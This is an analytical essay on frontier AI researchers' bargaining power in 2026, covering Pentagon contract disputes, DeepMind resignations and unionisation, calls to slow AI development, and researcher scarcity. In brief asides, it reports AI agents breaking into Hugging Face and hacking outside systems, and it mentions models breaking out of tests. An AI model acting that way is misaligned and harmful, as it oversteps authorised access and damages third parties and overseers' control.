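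Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She read the law as covering deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. That risk would also affect employees, because a company could tell its staff that it had no safe way to refuse.

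On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is limited evidence for a forecast.

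Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's contracts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so the courts could protect Anthropic from punishment but could not make the government accept the company's limits.

### Resignations at Google DeepMind

*Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026 by former researcher Alex Turner, describes his attempt to stop Google's contract by making the deal harder for the company internally. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic. He also wrote a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and sent a message to the chief executive. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Google signed the deal, and Turner says nobody evaluated the framework.

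Turner had better access than most employees, but Google could ignore him with little consequence. Dean would have been much harder to replace. If he had threatened to resign over the contract, Google might have had to choose between him and the contract, whereas his signature on a brief did not require the company to do anything. Turner also considers the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his framework even if Google had adopted it. This seems likely, given what happened to Anthropic.

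Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reports that she objected to Google's existing work for the American and Israeli militaries.

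Liguori's resignation did not change the military contracts, but it may have affected her former colleagues' terms of employment. She published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which banned them for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company is now looking to amend the clause for existing staff. OpenAI made a similar concession in 2024. A company can drop such a clause without losing customers, and keeping it after the publicity could make recruitment harder.

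Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, but Turner and Liguori could publish their reasons, and Liguori sent hers to everyone she worked with. That gave others a chance to follow them, though there has been no mass departure over the contract.

### The DeepMind union

A union could turn individual objections into a collective threat. On 5 May DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reported that staff were also discussing "research strikes", in which they would briefly stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant.

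The campaign's demands differ in how much they would cost Google:

- Google should end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI.
- Employees should be able to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds.
- An independent body should oversee the ethics of the company's work.

The right to refuse is probably the easiest to win, because Google could give the work to someone else. For the same reason, it would do little to stop the work unless many people used it.

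Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) says recognition would cover about 1,000 people, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. A union officer complained that Google had treated the meetings as a box-ticking exercise, and Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 1 December the staff were still waiting for the ballot, which they expected soon.

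In November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, though Prospect had made no show of strength. In *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Stan (2026) attributes the agreement to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

Winning the ballot would not force Google to negotiate about military contracts. Management argues that the unions could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday, and British law largely supports this position because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. The law also protects strikes mainly when they concern employment, so a strike over Google's choice of government customers might not be protected. A right to refuse certain projects fits the law better, since Google could write it into employment contracts.

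The staff would still have some leverage. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the campaign, reports that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing people and has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori argues that systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance, so their makers cannot withstand strikes. That holds only if enough essential staff walk out, and Google also employs AI researchers in the United States who could keep much of the work going. One DeepMind employee thought American AI staff cared more about the risk of human extinction than about military contracts, and many of them signed a letter in July about pacing AI development.

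So far the campaign has obtained meetings and an application for a ballot, but no change to a military contract. In 2018, Google's staff won their demand over Maven within a few months, without a recognised union. Google had much less military business to protect then, and the Pentagon had not yet shown what it might do to a company that refused.

### Limits on travel

Researchers who leave DeepMind can join a rival in another country, but some Chinese researchers have less freedom to do so. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that visitors might reveal secrets or that the American authorities might detain them. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier AI company, was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026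 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

These reports cover a small number of people and rely largely on unnamed sources, so we can't tell how common such limits are. The limits also vary in strictness, since someone can ignore advice not to travel but can't fly abroad without a passport. None of the three reports was about researchers who objected to military work. The limits seem intended to protect secrets and keep valuable companies in China.

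Travel limits still weaken a researcher's bargaining position, because they rule out foreign employers who might offer better terms. A researcher can move between Chinese companies, but the state has authority over all of them. Even temporary limits, like those on Qian Xuesen, can be useful to a state. AI methods change so quickly that a delay much shorter than his five years could leave a researcher's knowledge out of date.

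## Researchers' appeals to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Employees who opposed military contracts could win by persuading one company to turn down one customer. Researchers who think AI is developing too fast have a harder task, because a rival may overtake any company that slows down alone. They have mostly appealed to the whole industry or to governments. By December 2026 they had gained a great deal of public attention and the support of several chief executives, but no American law limited how fast a company could develop AI.

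In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading company announced a pause. Two months later the heads of the main AI companies signed a separate statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

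*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was the only AI company leader to support the pause letter, while all the major AI company leaders supported the extinction statement, which called for no restrictions. An October 2025 statement called for restrictions on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and no AI company leader had signed it by the end of that month. Most company leaders were willing to say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but they avoided statements that would have restricted their companies.

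### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems do the work of improving AI. They warned that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

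The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening:

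| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The staff totals presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher, but it was still far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023. The 2026 signers did not threaten to stop work. Some of them would have been very hard to replace, but Amodei would have been striking against a company he runs.

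OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Unlike the Google staff who had opposed their managers over Project Maven, the employees who signed were mostly speaking alongside their managers. The companies lost nothing by agreeing, because the signers had asked the government to act.

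The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option later. Some wanted more. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

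Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of a test or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. That probably explains how the organisers got so many senior names, but the ambiguity also lets a government satisfy the request by doing very little.

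### Why competitors' staff turned to the government

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly even though both would be better off cooperating. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. These invented numbers show how good each result is for one of them:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
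| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. A government could fix this by imposing a penalty of 3 on racing. Racing would then yield 1 if the rival slowed down and −1 if it raced, so slowing down, which still yields 3 or 0, would be the better choice in both cases.

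The penalty works only if the government can detect racing. If it catches half of all violations, the expected penalty falls to 1.5. Racing is then worth 2.5 against a rival that slows down and 0.5 against one that races, so a company should slow down only if it trusts its rival to do the same. This is why the signers asked for technical tools as well as rules. According to Nolan, the companies want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and apply it to everyone at once. They also need the slowdown to cover China, because a rule for American companies alone would leave the two countries in the same dilemma.

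The example assumes that a company gains by racing alone. If its leaders believed that racing would probably kill everyone, including themselves, they would not need a government to stop them. Many people at these companies seem to think the danger depends partly on who builds the most powerful systems, which gives each company a reason to be first.

The statement contains no pledge by staff to stop work if enough people at rival companies did too. Staff could have tried to solve the problem themselves with such a pledge, which would have given them leverage over both their employers and the government.

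### Coxon's resignation and the September call

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

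Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead to cut corners.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who had resigned from a much more senior safety role at OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had already turned the public against the industry, and that people also repeat a claim because others are repeating it. Neither explanation depends on how much Anthropic needed Coxon.

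Coxon's colleagues made his warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). Two other safety researchers at Anthropic supported Coxon's account. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

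On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed, according to Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Coxon may have hastened the essay, but he was not its only cause. Amodei had asked for binding regulation in June, using aviation as a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also just written that no company could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its model development, more because its agents had broken into Hugging Face than because of any resignation.

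Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments to help set the pace of AI development, and the United States to seek safety coordination with China. Anthropic could do only the first alone, and it has begun working with such evaluators. This changes how the company operates, but does not by itself slow development.

Supporting a slowdown also carried legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

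The subscribers will have trouble if they can show only that several executives held the same opinion. But a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that month urged companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework, which would look much more like an agreement. A limit set by law would carry less of this risk, which gave the companies another reason to want the government involved.

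### Amodei's proposal and its opponents

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

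Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning an industry getting the government to write rules in its favour. Some people who want much more regulation than Sacks does share his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

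Their objection is stronger against some of the principles than against others. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs Anthropic, so auditing rules could protect the leading companies. A compulsory wait would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model, and its rivals could use the time to catch up, so it would be an odd thing for Amodei to ask for if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's lead.

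### What the government has done

The government had begun intervening before the July statement. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Nolan reports that officials then forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. These measures controlled what companies sold, but the signers were more worried about what companies might do with unreleased models in their own laboratories.

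In mid-September Trump was still saying that AI needed no regulation, a view that *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called foolish. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent board oversight. Trump also said he might set up a 10-person safety board, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

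The accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Basu presents it mainly as a response to a run of AI safety failures, so the employees deserve only part of the credit for its contents. Their request for an international effort has also achieved little. In September, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

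Public attention could still affect policy later. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, after Coxon's post, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll reports no earlier figure, so it can't show how many people he persuaded.

### Staying or leaving

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

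The usual argument for staying is that a company will replace anyone who leaves, probably with someone less worried about the risks. It applies better to Robinson's job than to Coxon's. A less candid replacement for Robinson could write worse safety reports for OpenAI, whereas Coxon had been helping to make models more capable, which he thought was happening too fast.

Staff can also use their employer to influence its rivals. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its position at the frontier a "calculated bet" because it thinks powerful AI is coming anyway and wants safety-focused companies among the leaders. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, scarce researchers can change several companies by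 choosing between them, without striking. However, he is describing his own success, and he concedes that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

Insiders can also warn managers about dangers that outsiders can't see, but managers may ignore the warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

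Critics such as the computer scientist Cal Newport object to people who put the risk of extinction above 10% and keep working. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Respected safety researchers who stay may also reassure customers, regulators and recruits that a company is responsible. The physicists who refused Star Wars money in 1985 similarly worried about lending their names to a programme they opposed. But if every worried researcher left, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice a problem and confirm a colleague's warning, as Hubinger did for Coxon.

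Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon ended by asking his former colleagues whether they would keep working without objecting or call for different conditions. They could call for different conditions without resigning. Even if a company can easily replace one researcher, it may not be able to replace a few hundred at once, and this will remain untested if they all stay because they believe they are replaceable.

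Researchers who stay have more leverage if their employer knows what would make them leave. Someone who plans to object only when the danger becomes obvious may wait too long, as many doubters at Los Alamos did when they put off the argument until after the test.

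## How scarce frontier AI researchers are

Estimates of the number of skilled AI researchers range from about a hundred to 300,000 because they define "skilled" differently. The highest includes people who apply existing methods in ordinary businesses, while the lowest covers only people who know how to make a model as good as the best in the world.

### What the counts include

Belfield (2020) quoted two estimates of the number of AI specialists. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, put it at 300,000, and Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI services, put it at between 22,400 and 36,500. The two ends of Element AI's range come from separate counts. The lower is the number of people who wrote papers for leading AI conferences in 2018 (VentureBeat 2019). The higher, 36,524 before rounding, is the number of people who publicly presented themselves as AI specialists, mostly on LinkedIn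 (Element AI 2019).

Element AI had already published several other totals. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* explains how the company reached them, and BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports a stricter search from the same year.

| Estimate | Who it counts | Method | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
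| Under 10,000 (Element AI, 2017) | People active at AI conferences over seven years | Rough search of conference records | Misses people who don't publish |
| 6,138 (Element AI, 2018) | Experts who list particular AI software tools | Strict LinkedIn search | Misses people with sparse profiles |
| About 22,000 (Element AI, 2018) | People with recent doctorates, AI terms and coding skills on their profiles | LinkedIn search | Favours Western, English-language profiles |
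| Up to 90,000 (Element AI, 2018) | The same, with doctorates from any year | LinkedIn search | Includes people who have left research |
| 200,000 to 300,000 (Tencent, 2017) | Researchers and industry practitioners | Company white paper | Includes people who only apply existing methods |

Element AI's results for 2018 differ almost fifteenfold, although the company searched the same website each time. Element AI also had a reason to make researchers look rare, since businesses that couldn't hire their own might pay for its services. Its chief executive said he wanted governments and universities to train more people. Someone could appear in all of these counts without having trained a large model.

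Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, gave the lowest figure in *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from early in President Trump's second term. He said an accomplished technologist had once told him that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The figure is one unnamed person's guess, and Bahat says the number has grown since.

Bahat uses the figure to argue that AI staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. He says most technology companies could fill a vacancy from thousands of candidates, but an AI company that loses its staff might not survive. Doctorates take years to earn, and the work includes running clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. He concedes that executives control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that others will replace people who resign.

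The point about doctorates is the weaker part of Bahat's argument. Universities were already training more people, and the number of conference authors rose 19% between 2017 and 2018. But a student can't learn to run a giant cluster at a university that doesn't have one. People mostly learn this at frontier companies, so the number who can do it grows as those companies hire.

Those companies have hired quickly. According to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, Anthropic had 85 employees in January 2023 and OpenAI had 375 that February. By May 2026, Anthropic had an estimated 3,000 to 5,000, and OpenAI was planning to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), a recruiting guide that credits CNBC. The LinkedIn headcounts that accompanied the July statement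 on pacing AI were higher, totaling about 26,300 with Google DeepMind included. LinkedIn probably overstates OpenAI's staff, because it showed more people in July than the company planned to have in December.

These totals cover all staff, and there is no reliable public count of researchers alone. Job advertisements don't provide one either, because a single listing for a research engineer might produce ten hires or none, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If we guess that between a tenth and a third of the companies' staff on LinkedIn do research, the three companies would have roughly 2,600 to 8,800 researchers in total.

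Anthropic's early history makes Bahat's figure more believable than it sounds. Anthropic had 85 employees in all in January 2023 and released the first Claude that March, so a team of fewer than a hundred researchers could build a model near the frontier. But OpenAI and Google also had such teams, so a hundred looks low for the whole world even then. The figure is more plausible as a count of the people who understood the entire process than of those who knew an important part of it.

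### What pay shows

Pay for the best-known AI researchers has risen sharply. Belfield cited a 2018 report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year and top names could make millions. Bahat put pay packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. In 2025 Meta began offering packages worth over $100 million.

Employers wouldn't bid this much if equally good people were easy to find, but a company can pay a researcher a very high salary and still be able to manage without them. When a company's budget is very large, even a small difference in skill can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, and one researcher's ideas would make that spending 1% more productive than the next-best candidate's would. The first researcher is worth an extra $100 million a year, even though the company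 could hire the second and barely notice a delay.

Employers also pay more when they have more money. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than major public technology companies. Rivalry raises pay further. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, OpenAI loses one, so Meta may be willing to pay more than the value the researcher will add to its own work. Pay is therefore good evidence that top researchers are scarce, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long replacing them would take.

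### Companies built by researchers who left

Anthropic is the best example of researchers taking their know-how elsewhere. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and it released a competitive model within about two years. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its valuation then exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

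Few groups of departing researchers can expect to repeat this, because they also need a lot of money. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) warned that even the smartest approach would fail without billions in funding. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, has already lost researchers to OpenAI and Meta.

In 2025 Meta, which already had plenty of money and computing power, set out to hire researchers away from its rivals. Nobody outside the company has a full list of whom it hired. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves*, an automated scan of press reports, identified 14 researchers who went to Meta from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind. Another scan, Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves*, found only seven from OpenAI, and three people who had moved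 from Meta to OpenAI by August 2025. The scans are too unreliable to give a total, but in both, Meta's hiring was the largest such wave.

More than a year later, Meta had competitive models but not the best ones. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder and claimed leading results on tasks that AI agents carry out. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored the standard version at 44 on its general index in November, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This suggests that a company can't reach the frontier within a year by hiring a few dozen famous people. It doesn't show that the hiring failed, because Meta might have done much worse without its new staff.

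One explanation is that much of the know-how belongs to teams. A researcher who leaves OpenAI knows which ideas worked there, but may not know how colleagues prepared the data or kept the cluster running. The designers at Los Alamos also depended on engineers and production staff. Meta's experience therefore supports the idea that a whole research organisation is hard to replace, and counts somewhat against the idea that a few star researchers can rebuild one.

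Companies still compete for the most prominent researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, whose work underpinned the generative AI boom, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, according to The Information.

### How long rivals take to catch up

Exclusive knowledge gives researchers less leverage if others can soon work it out. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, when the leading open-weight model came from the Chinese company Z.ai. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with stolen plans.

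The real gap is probably somewhat longer, because these comparisons use released models. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's internal models had gained 10.5 points since August, so the 6.9-point difference represents about two months of progress. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the answers of a rival's released model, so some of their catching up depends on having a leader to imitate.

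Even so, much of what a researcher knows about current methods seems to stop being exclusive within a year. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, expects non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months to slow hiring at new companies. Californian courts would not enforce most of these, but if a researcher elsewhere waited out a full year, open-weight developers might already have matched the secrets the researcher brought. The researcher's judgement about what to try next would stay useful for longer.

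A walkout can harm a company even if it could catch up quickly, because the company wants to stay ahead. If each month's delay did 30 units of harm through lost customers, a four-month delay would do 120, as much as the year-long delay in the hypothetical bomb project.

### People or computing power

Researchers have less leverage if computing power is the input their employer can't get enough of. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. As 机器之心 reports, he wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including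 some that advanced the frontier. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one training run.

This seems to favour the researchers, since people have to find better algorithms. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A company can use a modest amount of compute for the final training run and far more to work out how to do that run.

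Other studies suggest that the two inputs depend on each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that three improvements that work at any scale together made training about 3.5 times as efficient in a small experiment. Improvements that depend on scale can give gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only to developers with enough compute to use them. A researcher who knows about scale-dependent improvements loses much of that advantage by moving to a small start-up, so only a few employers can make a credible rival offer.

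Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple formula for this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, losing half of its research labour would slow a company's progress to about 68% of its former speed (0.5^0.55), while losing half of its research compute would slow it to about 73%. People are therefore slightly the scarcer input, but the difference is too small to matter because the exponents are rough assumptions.

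The formula is more useful for comparing walkouts. If 5% of equally productive researchers left, progress would slow by only about 3%. If 97% left, which is the share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023, progress would fall to about 15% of its former speed. But researchers aren't equally productive. If a hundred people did half of the useful work, losing them would slow progress by about a third, however many colleagues stayed. The formula also counts work done by AI systems as labour, so a walkout would slow a company less if it had automated more of its research.

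A company's spending is a poor guide to whether compute or researchers are scarcer. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that compute made up most of the spending at Anthropic and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. But a company can spend more on something because it needs a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs. A frontier company could therefore get more compute by outbidding other users, but it can't hire many experienced frontier researchers except from a few rivals.

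Companies are buying compute as if they were short of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the money it had on hand, and expects it to need more. Yet in November METR had still seen no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That doesn't prove compute is plentiful, because Anthropic's spending on it was growing fourfold a year (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*).

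Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to match a leading model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models over time, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that Kaplan's disclosure meant dangerous models were already within reach of unmonitored developers. Another user replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models, and that its strongest ones might have used more compute.

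Some of the most valuable know-how may also stay with a company when researchers leave. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only small models and only the first stage of training, so the result may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a company keeps its researchers' largest contribution when they leave, because it owns the data they prepared, though it loses the people who know how to improve that data further.

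### The number that matters for a strike

A reasonable range for each definition is:

- **People who could lead the training of a frontier model from start to finish:** about a hundred to several hundred.
- **Research staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:** roughly 2,600 to 8,800 in 2026.
- **People with research training in AI:** about 5,000 to 90,000 in 2018, depending on whether they had to be publishing or only to have a relevant doctorate.
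- **People who could build or apply AI systems:** about 36,500 to 300,000 in the late 2010s, and probably far more now.

The last two groups matter little to a strike at a frontier company, because most of their members couldn't take over the work within a few months. The first group matters most, but its members work for several competing companies. A strike at one company needs only the few dozen to perhaps two hundred people there whose work their colleagues can't cover. It also needs their counterparts at rival companies to turn down the vacancies, which would be hard if the jobs paid what Meta has offered.

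## How automated AI research changes researchers' leverage

A strike at a frontier AI company works only if nobody else can do the strikers' jobs, and AI systems may soon do some of that work. In May 2026 Lovely argued that AI researchers' power was near its peak because they were working to make themselves obsolete. Once AI can do research without them, a company can buy chips instead of employing its most expensive and irreplaceable workers. Lovely urged researchers to think about what they could win while they still had leverage. He expected full automation to come after 2026, and he doubted that staff could stop their employers from pursuing it.

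The investor Michael Dempsey had made a similar argument about AI safety researchers a couple of months earlier, when he thought they might stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. He also expected companies to care less about pleasing researchers once they went public, which could happen even if AI replaced nobody.

Safety researchers may never have had much leverage of their own, though. If a company funds safety work mainly to retain the people who make its models more capable, safety researchers' leverage depends on when AI can replace those people. Dempsey also thought safety would be among the hardest work to automate, which is hard to reconcile with his short estimate of how long safety researchers will stay scarce.

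A more general problem with the peak argument is that automation can make some researchers harder to do without before it replaces them.

### When AI complements researchers

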